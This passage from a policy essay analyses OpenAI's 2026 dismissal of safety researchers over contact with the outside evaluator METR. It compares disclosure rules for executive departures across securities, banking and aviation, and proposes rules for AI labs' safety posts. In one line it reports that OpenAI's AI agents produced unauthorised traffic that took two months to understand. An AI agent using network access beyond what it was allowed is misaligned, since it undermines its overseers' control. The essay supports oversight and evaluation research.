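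The researchers' fear that OpenAI would drop METR therefore did not come true, but their fear of narrower access may have. On 12 September, before the dismissals, Altman had pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the new programme fell far short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme did not meet the pledge. He thought it plausibly met OpenAI's separate commitments under an agreement with the White House.

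This is roughly what we would expect if OpenAI valued outside evaluation but wanted closer control over what evaluators saw. It counts against the idea that the company fired Korbak to get rid of METR, but less against retaliation in general, because a company can keep an evaluator and still punish an employee for being too frank with it. The public row may also have made it harder for OpenAI to drop METR, in which case the relationship continued partly because of the letter.

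The programme may also have fallen short of the pledge for reasons unrelated to the dismissals. OpenAI was tightening its security after the September pause, which was a reason not to give outsiders the same access as staff. Altman may have promised more than his lawyers and security team would accept. OpenAI also presented the November programme as a first phase, so access may widen.

An independent review could examine the evidence without publishing it. The oversight groups that received the letter are obvious candidates to request one. The reviewers should not report to the head of safety, who told Korbak of his dismissal, or to the executive whose email Wang allegedly opened. They would need the access logs, the messages to METR and the files on comparable breaches. They should also ask whether the three researchers had a chance to answer the allegations before OpenAI decided to dismiss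 them. The WilmerHale lawyers criticised the board in 2024 for denying Altman that chance. OpenAI has called its investigation "thorough", but that does not show that the researchers were given a chance to respond.

The behaviour of remaining staff is hard to interpret so far. David Robinson published his criticism of OpenAI two days after news of the dismissals broke, but he was leaving and complained mainly about the company's pace. More departures from the safety team would not prove that the dismissals were unjustified, since staff might leave out of anger at a justified dismissal that OpenAI had explained badly.

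### Whether staff become afraid to talk

A dismissal can frighten other employees even if it was fair, because they react to what they think happened. The three researchers wrote that "terminations such as ours, executed and communicated so abruptly" were "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI, and that the company's communications had left staff afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the firings were not about speaking out. Even if that is true, staff who do not believe it may still keep quiet.

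Vague reasons probably make this effect worse. Suppose OpenAI employees have 100 conversations with outside evaluators in a month, and five of those conversations break a rule. If the company explains the rule, staff can avoid those five. If it says only that someone mishandled information, nervous staff might cancel 40 conversations without knowing which ones are forbidden. On average, they would cancel 38 of the 95 allowed conversations and only two of the five that break the rule, so the company would disrupt evaluation more and protect its secrets less than if it had explained the rule.

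Fear among staff also makes a favourable evaluation less reassuring. In another invented example, a lab has a 20% chance of a serious problem, which three employees would know about. Each would have a 60% chance of telling METR, independently of the others, and nobody raises false alarms.

| Chance that each employee speaks | Chance that METR hears of a real problem | Chance of a problem if METR hears nothing |
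|---|---|---|
| 60% | 94% | 2% |
| 20% | 49% | 11% |

METR might ask the same questions and write the same report in both cases, but hearing nothing from staff would mean much less in the second. Assessors with access to models and code depend less on staff because they can find some problems themselves. They still need employees to tell them about a warning that a manager ignored or a test that someone decided not to run.

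The evidence that the October dismissals made the safety team less willing to talk is thin. It comes from the three researchers, who had an interest in describing the harm as serious and could no longer see how colleagues behaved at work. They probably still had friends there and may well have known of real cases of fear, but a few cases would not show that the whole team had changed. Some of the fear may also have come from the researchers' public warnings rather than from the dismissals.

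The anonymous signatures on the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter suggest that some staff were afraid long before October. Finding that staff are nervous now would therefore not show that the dismissals caused it. Outsiders would need to know whether people became less willing to talk after 1 October, and whether the change was greater at OpenAI than at other labs.

Use of OpenAI's anonymous hotline could be a misleading measure of whether staff feel safe raising concerns. A fall could mean that they were frightened or had fewer concerns, while a rise could mean that they no longer dared to raise concerns openly. An anonymous survey would be more useful, particularly if an outside organisation ran it and asked whether people had avoided talking to an evaluator, and why.

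The new assessors may be able to collect some of this evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for talking with employees, resolving disputes and publishing results. Giving staff written permission to answer the assessors' questions would remove much of the uncertainty, if it stated what they may share and protected those who stayed within the limits. If METR also reported how many employees it approached, how many declined and whether a manager was present, outsiders could judge how freely staff spoke without relying on OpenAI or the people it dismissed.

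## Rules on explaining departures, and whether labs need new ones

No law required OpenAI to explain the October dismissals in public, so it could decide how much to say. Listed companies, banks and airlines have less freedom. The rules for each differ in whom a company must tell about a departure, how soon, and whether it has to give a reason. American regulators once proposed making listed companies explain why their executives leave, but dropped the idea.

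### What listed companies in America must disclose

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires these companies to report important events publicly on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. Under Item 5.02 of the form, a company must report the departure of its chief executive, its president, or its head of finance, accounting or operations. A 2006 change added every "named executive officer" (Posner, *Reminder*). In practice, these are mostly the best-paid executives, whose pay the company already discloses. The company must give the date of the departure but does not have to give the reason.

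A listed lab would therefore have to report losing its head of safety only if that person was among its best-paid executives. The rule covers Google DeepMind's leaders only if they are among the officers whose departures its parent company, Alphabet, must report.

The rule is harder to evade for the people it covers. Under SEC staff guidance, removing an officer's duties counts as a termination even if they keep their title and stay at the company. If Joshua Achiam had held a covered post at a listed company, the loss of his mission alignment role in February 2026 would probably have required a filing, five months before he resigned. The duty to report starts when someone gives notice, even orally, of a decision to leave, but not while they are only considering it.

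In June 2002, the SEC proposed requiring companies to give reasons for officers' exits. The SEC's *Final Rule* of 2004 records three objections that persuaded the agency to drop the requirement. Some commenters thought that disclosing an illness would embarrass the person leaving. Others warned that an officer who disputed the company's explanation might sue for defamation. Others thought that publishing a disagreement between two officers about policy or strategy would interfere with how companies make decisions. The commenters were predicting the effects of a rule that had never been in force, but their arguments apply to AI labs almost unchanged.

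The rules are stricter for directors. A company must describe the circumstances if it removes a director for cause, or if a director resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices and an executive officer knows about the disagreement. Posner (2004), in *SEC Posts Form 8-K Final Rules*, points out that this duty no longer depends on the company receiving a letter from the director. If the director does write one about the circumstances, the company must file it publicly. But a board can still decide not to renominate a troublesome director without filing anything.

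Hewlett-Packard's lawyers read the duty narrowly. In May 2006 the company's board discussed an investigation into leaks to the press and voted to ask one director to resign. Another director, the venture capitalist Thomas Perkins, objected strongly to how the board was handling the matter and resigned. Four days later the company reported his resignation without mentioning a disagreement. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Hewlett-Packard Company* (2007), the company had concluded on legal advice that Perkins had disagreed only with the chairman, not with the company. The SEC rejected that conclusion because the dispute concerned corporate governance and the handling of sensitive information.

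In a later filing, Hewlett-Packard (2006) stressed that Perkins had given no written reasons when he resigned. But everyone at the meeting had heard his reasons, and the minutes recorded his "strong objections". The company disclosed more only in September, three and a half months after its first filing, after Perkins and SEC staff had begun asking questions. The Associated Press reported in *Hewlett-Packard settles SEC claim over director’s resignation tied to spying scandal* (2007) that the company's settlement with the SEC included no fine and no admission of guilt.

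A lab could easily make the same argument, that its head of safety had merely fallen out with the chief executive. The Hewlett-Packard order would help a regulator reject it. But the rule worked in that case only after the person who left complained, and the company faced minor consequences for breaking it.

There is little evidence that Item 5.02 produces candid reasons. Eckstein and Granov found that companies almost never disclose a disagreement. Audit Analytics' *CEO and CFO Departures* notes that the amount of information in filings "varies greatly", particularly for executives. The filings are better at showing whether an exit was forced, as Starbucks' filing did in 2024. SEC staff also check whether companies file on time. Barnes & Thornburg's *SEC Staff Comments on Director Resignation Form 8-K Timeliness* describes a recent case in which the staff questioned the timing of a report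 about a director.

Occasionally a filing reveals far more. In 2005 a director who resigned from Corinthian Colleges, a for-profit chain, wrote a four-page letter about the problems he had seen there, and the company filed it. Corinthian collapsed ten years later, but one case cannot show that such letters usually come before trouble.

Item 4.01, which covers changes of auditor, is better designed to expose a dispute. The company must state whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand for reappointment or was dismissed, so readers learn whether the company forced the auditor out. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure* advises companies to use exactly those terms. The company must also report any disagreement with the auditor from the past two financial years that would have appeared in the audit report if it had not been resolved, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.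 It then has to ask the auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's account, and file that letter.

An auditor can contradict a former client more safely than most employees can contradict a former employer, because an accounting firm has other clients and its own lawyers. The firm still has some reason to be tactful, since future clients may read the letter.

### Rules under which the regulator hears more than the public

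British banks, insurers and investment firms need a regulator's approval for their senior managers and must report when one leaves. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's rules, a firm has seven business days to file a notice called Form C. The firm must add details if it dismissed or suspended the manager, if the manager resigned while under investigation, or if anything else casts doubt on the manager's fitness for such a job. The authority's public register shows that the manager no longer holds the post, but not these details. A future employer in the industry can learn more, because former employers have to provide a reference covering the past six years and may not sign agreements that limit what they disclose in it.

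This system is mainly designed to catch unfit managers. A safety leader who resigns because a lab ignored good advice has done nothing wrong, so the lab could honestly file a form with no details. A version for AI labs would have to cover the company's conduct as well as the manager's.

When a registered broker leaves an American brokerage firm, the firm has 30 days to file Form U5 stating the reason, and the public can look up some of what the form contains. In *Rosenberg v. MetLife* (2007), New York's highest court decided that brokers cannot sue a firm for defamation over what it writes on the form. Courts in some other states give firms less protection.

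Airlines have the simplest rule. The Federal Aviation Administration requires large American airlines to employ a director of safety and a few other managers, such as a chief pilot and a director of maintenance. An airline must tell the agency within ten days if it replaces any of these managers or if a post becomes vacant, but it doesn't have to say why.

| Rule | Who learns of the exit | Deadline | Does the company have to explain? |
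|---|---|---|---|
| Item 5.02, officers | The public | 4 business days | No |
| Item 5.02, directors | The public | 4 business days | Yes, after a disagreement or a removal for cause |
| Item 4.01, auditors | The public | 4 business days | It must report serious disagreements and file the auditor's letter |
| Form C, British senior managers | The regulator, with the bare fact made public | 7 business days | Yes, if there are concerns about the manager |
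| Form U5, American brokers | The regulator, with part made public | 30 days | Yes |
| American airlines' safety posts | The regulator | 10 days | No |

Neither the British nor the aviation regulator publishes the notices it receives, so outsiders cannot measure how candid they are. Filers may be franker on a confidential form than on a public one because it is less likely to provoke a lawsuit, but this is only a reasonable guess.

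### What binds AI labs now

The laws written for frontier AI labs mostly deal with incidents and published safety plans. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires labs to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large labs must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

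SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A lab may not punish staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It may not use a contract to prevent such reports either. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These provisions do not obviously cover an employee who speaks to an outside evaluator, so they might have given little protection to Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed, by his account, over how he had communicated with METR.

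New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require annual independent audits from 2028. Employees in both states can also use general whistleblower laws. But all three state laws cover safety plans and incidents, so a lab doesn't have to tell any of the states when its head of safety leaves.

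The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office by deadlines that depend on the harm, and not to retaliate against staff who take concerns to the authorities. They also agree to make clear who is responsible for managing the gravest risks and to give those people enough resources. A safety post that stayed empty for months might breach that last commitment, but the code does not require the lab to report the vacancy.

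When OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025, it gave undertakings to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI kept a safety and security committee with the power to halt a release, and the company agreed to give Delaware advance notice of significant changes in its governance. OpenAI would probably have to give notice before weakening that committee, but probably not for Johannes Heidecke's departure as head of safety systems.

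Labs that list on the stock market will become subject to some of the older rules. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing, and Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic is preparing one. Investors will then learn within days if a chief executive leaves. If a director resigns over a disagreement, investors should learn of the disagreement as well.

Outsiders should not expect the SEC to add a rule about safety leaders soon. Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) says that SEC chairman Paul Atkins and James Moloney, who runs the agency's corporation finance division, want to remove requirements that burden companies without meaningfully helping investors. In May 2026 the SEC proposed what it called the most significant overhaul of company reporting in two decades, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Morrison & Foerster Discuss SEC Proposal Scaling Back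 Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026). The proposal would reduce what most companies disclose about executive pay. Those pay disclosures determine which executives count as "named" under Item 5.02, so if companies have to name fewer people, they will also have fewer departures to report.

### One resignation under four possible rules

Most proposals for AI labs cover whistleblowing, audits and records of decisions, with little on departures. In 2024 the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for an anonymous way to reach regulators, and in May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers. Rules in other industries suggest four ways to handle departures: giving a public reason, giving a regulator a confidential reason, allowing the person leaving to publish a statement, and giving prompt notice when a safety post becomes vacant.

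An invented case shows how much the rules differ. The head of safety testing at a private lab asks for three more weeks to test a model. The chief executive refuses, releases the model on schedule, and gives the head of products her power to delay releases. She resigns a month later and leaves the next day. She has also been ill over the winter, which is a private matter. Her settlement allows both sides to say only that she is leaving "to pursue new opportunities". The lab takes four months to replace her.

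| Rule | What the public would probably learn | What a regulator would probably learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public reason | She and the lab had "different views on priorities" | The same |
| Confidential reason | Nothing about her case | The chief executive overruled her and moved her power to delay releases |
| Her own statement | Her account, if she is willing to publish it | The same |
| Notice of the vacancy | Her post is empty and the head of products can now delay releases | The same |

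### Public reasons

The strongest argument for requiring labs to explain departures publicly is that people outside the lab bear the risk if it removes someone for being careful. A chief executive who had to explain the exit might hesitate to punish that person. A listed company's share price may already fall if it is vague about a departure, but the evidence for that is moderate at best, and a private lab has no daily share price.

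The main difficulty is that a company could satisfy a loosely written rule with an explanation that is true but vague. "Different views on priorities", for example, could equally describe a disagreement about the marketing budget. A regulator could ask for more detail, but past disclosures under Item 5.02 suggest that companies will disclose as little as they can.

A narrower question than why she left would help. The rule could require the lab to say whether she had objected in writing to a release or testing decision in the past year, and what the lab then decided. The lab could answer from its files without guessing at her motives or mentioning her illness. This copies the rule for auditors, which covers particular disagreements. It would miss objections that staff raised only in conversation, and managers might discourage people from putting objections in writing.

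Asking about documents would also reduce the risk of defamation, because the lab would report what she wrote without having to judge her character. Legislators could go further and protect honest statements from lawsuits, as New York's court did for brokers' forms. But that protection would also make it safer for a lab to damage someone's career. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October would be unlikely to welcome a rule that let the company publish its accusations without the risk of being sued.

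The SEC's commenters worried about interference in corporate decisions, and a board that had to publish its reasons might keep a bad chief executive to avoid a public fight. It might also take away a safety leader's duties but let her keep her title. The SEC's guidance on removed duties would solve the second problem. The first is harder, but the requirement might also make a board prepare its case better than OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

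A lab can take a smaller step without a new law. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *The New Form 8-K Regulations* (2004) reports advice from Stephen Cutler, then the SEC's head of enforcement, for companies that dismiss an important employee for an ethical breach. He recommended telling the rest of the staff what the punishment was and why, as far as privacy allowed. OpenAI's remaining safety researchers would have benefited from such an explanation in October. Cutler's advice would not help much with a resignation, where the company has punished nobody.

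On balance, public reasons make more sense for dismissals, where somebody made a decision and had grounds for it, than for resignations.

### Confidential reasons for a regulator

A regulator could require a lab to explain a leader's departure privately and attach any written objections she had made. It could then interview her and ask for relevant test results. Any illness would stay out of public view, and the lab would have less reason to fear that a frank answer would reach the press.

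The regulator could interview every safety leader who left, because there would be few of them. If five labs each had ten safety leaders and a fifth of them left every year, it would receive ten reports a year. Interviewing everyone is better than waiting for complaints, because a lab could not tell from the interview itself which of its former staff had criticised it. The rule would need to override any settlement that stopped someone from answering. SEC Rule 21F-17 is a precedent. It forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting possible securities violations to the agency.

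However, a confidential report is useful only if the regulator acts on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Switzerland's financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. A regulator of AI labs could fail in the same way, and the public would not find out until afterwards. No American agency supervises labs as closely as financial regulators supervise banks. California's Office of Emergency Services can receive an incident report, but judging whether a lab was right to overrule its head of testing requires different expertise.

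The regulator could let outsiders check its work to some extent by publishing yearly totals of how many safety leaders had left, how many had objected to a decision in writing beforehand, and how many cases it had followed up. With about two exits per lab each year, figures for individual labs would often identify people, so the regulator would have to combine figures from several labs or several years.

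Secrecy can also be unfair to the person leaving, because a lab could give the regulator a damaging account of her that she never sees. She should receive a copy and be able to reply, as directors can under Item 5.02. With that protection, confidential reporting seems clearly better than public explanations for finding out whether someone resigned over safety.

### A statement from the person leaving

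Under the third rule, the lab would have to publish any statement the departing leader wanted to attach to the announcement. The public would then hear from the person who knows most about her reasons. The lab would also have to be more careful with its own version, because she could contradict it the same day.

Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley all lost their seats on OpenAI's board when Altman returned in 2023. If OpenAI had been a listed company, it would probably have had to describe their disagreement. But the rule requires management's version of the disagreement, and Altman was back in charge by then. The directors' right to have a letter filed would have mattered more than the company's description, and might have brought out Toner's account months sooner.

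A bitter departing leader could use this right to publish false accusations or reveal secrets that help competitors or hackers, so the right would need limits. She could remain liable for statements she knew to be false, and the lab could publish a reply. An independent reviewer could remove trade secrets and security details, since the lab would be tempted to remove criticism too.

A departing leader may also prefer to stay silent. She might want to work at another lab, or her current lab could offer her a larger settlement for not using her right to explain her departure. The law could forbid such deals, but it could not stop her from worrying about her next employer. Directors already have this right, and almost none of them disclose disagreements, which suggests that few people would use it.

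If many people did start to use it, readers might assume that anyone who attached no statement had something to hide, and a person who had left for a private reason, such as illness, would feel pressed to explain. The notice could reduce that pressure by stating that the lab had offered her the chance to attach one and that people often decline for personal reasons. This right has little downside and should exist, but outsiders should not conclude much when someone leaves without using it.

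### Notice of a vacant safety post

Under the airline rule, the lab would have to report within ten days that the post was empty. A version for labs should also require them to name any temporary replacement and say who now holds each of the post's powers. In the invented case, outsiders would learn that the head of products could now decide whether to delay a release. That would be worrying whether the previous holder left because of an argument, an illness or a better offer.

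Two cases suggest this information would be worth having. If outsiders had been told promptly that Chloé Bakalar had left OpenAI, or that the chief risk officer had left Silicon Valley Bank, they could have asked who was doing that person's work, even without knowing the reason for the departure.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues' study of directors provides some broader support, because the surprise departures that preceded trouble could be identified without the stated reasons. Alpha Architect (2017), summarizing the study, adds that returns around merger announcements were 1.7% lower when a director had left unexpectedly beforehand. The CFA Institute (2017) stresses that these results hold only on average and may have other explanations. Outsiders can therefore learn something from notice of an exit even when no reason is given, but not enough to condemn a particular company.

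A rule that requires a lab to say only that someone no longer holds a job raises few privacy or defamation problems, because the lab discloses nothing else about the person. Boards also have little reason to fear such a rule. It could encourage speculation, and competitors might use the notices to find teams to recruit from, although news of prominent departures usually gets out anyway.

The more serious weakness is that a lab could avoid the rule by renaming or abolishing the post. OpenAI has disbanded several safety teams since 2024, and when asked about Bakalar, it replied that no single person is responsible for ethics. Airlines cannot do this, because aviation rules specify which jobs must exist. A law for labs would have to specify a few functions, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and deciding whether to halt a release, and require a named person for each. Specifying functions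 and leaving job titles to the lab would mostly answer the objection that labs organise themselves differently and that fixed posts would soon look outdated.

This is the easiest of the four rules to justify because it gives outsiders the most useful information about what happened to safety work after a departure, and it doesn't require anyone to be candid about a quarrel. Outsiders still can't use it to determine whether safety caused the departure.

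### Disclosing safety conditions directly

In the invented case, the most important fact is that the lab released a model before its safety staff had finished testing it. That would matter just as much if the head of testing had stayed. Outsiders watch departures so closely largely because they cannot see such decisions, so some proposals focus on the decisions.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report by the evaluation group Apollo Research, predicts that labs will use their most advanced systems internally before giving outsiders access, and may never release them. It recommends that before using a system internally, labs give selected staff and government agencies information about its abilities, test results and safety measures. Industries that handle dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides already share safety information with selected recipients.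 Limiting who receives the information reduces the risk to trade secrets but requires the public to trust those recipients. Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, co-authored the report.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording every consequential decision in writing before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and who made it. An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would see a summary that named the person responsible for the decision and noted if that person had overridden a warning. The critics' names would stay confidential. The head of testing's request for three more weeks would then be on record before she resigned, so nobody would have to work out from her farewell message whether she had made it.

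Such records could become as scripted as farewell messages. A lab might log only mild objections, or treat a series of small decisions as too minor to record. Someone independent therefore has to check them, and it is hard for a checker to stay independent if the lab pays them. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars before both firms collapsed. They suggest that labs pay into a common fund that an independent body would manage. Illinois's audits should provide some evidence of how well outside checks work, but not before 2028.

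Incident reports have a different limitation, since a company can report only what it has recognised. OpenAI took two months to understand its agents' unauthorised traffic, and a 72-hour deadline that starts when a company recognises an incident would not have shortened that time. An auditor reviewing the traffic records in May might have shortened it.

There is some indirect evidence that better information makes departures matter less. In the working paper by Bar-Hava and colleagues, share prices fell and analysts lowered their forecasts after directors resigned with vague, uncheckable or missing reasons. The reaction seemed milder at companies investors already knew more about. The same may be true of AI labs. Readers learned more about Anthropic's monitoring from METR's review of the company's risk report in October than from any of the year's resignations.

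People who leave would still matter if labs were audited, because they can help auditors work out where to look. A former head of testing can tell them which tests the lab cut short and which warnings it never wrote down. Illinois and other states could require auditors to offer an interview to everyone who has left a lab's safety teams in the past year and to publish how many accepted.
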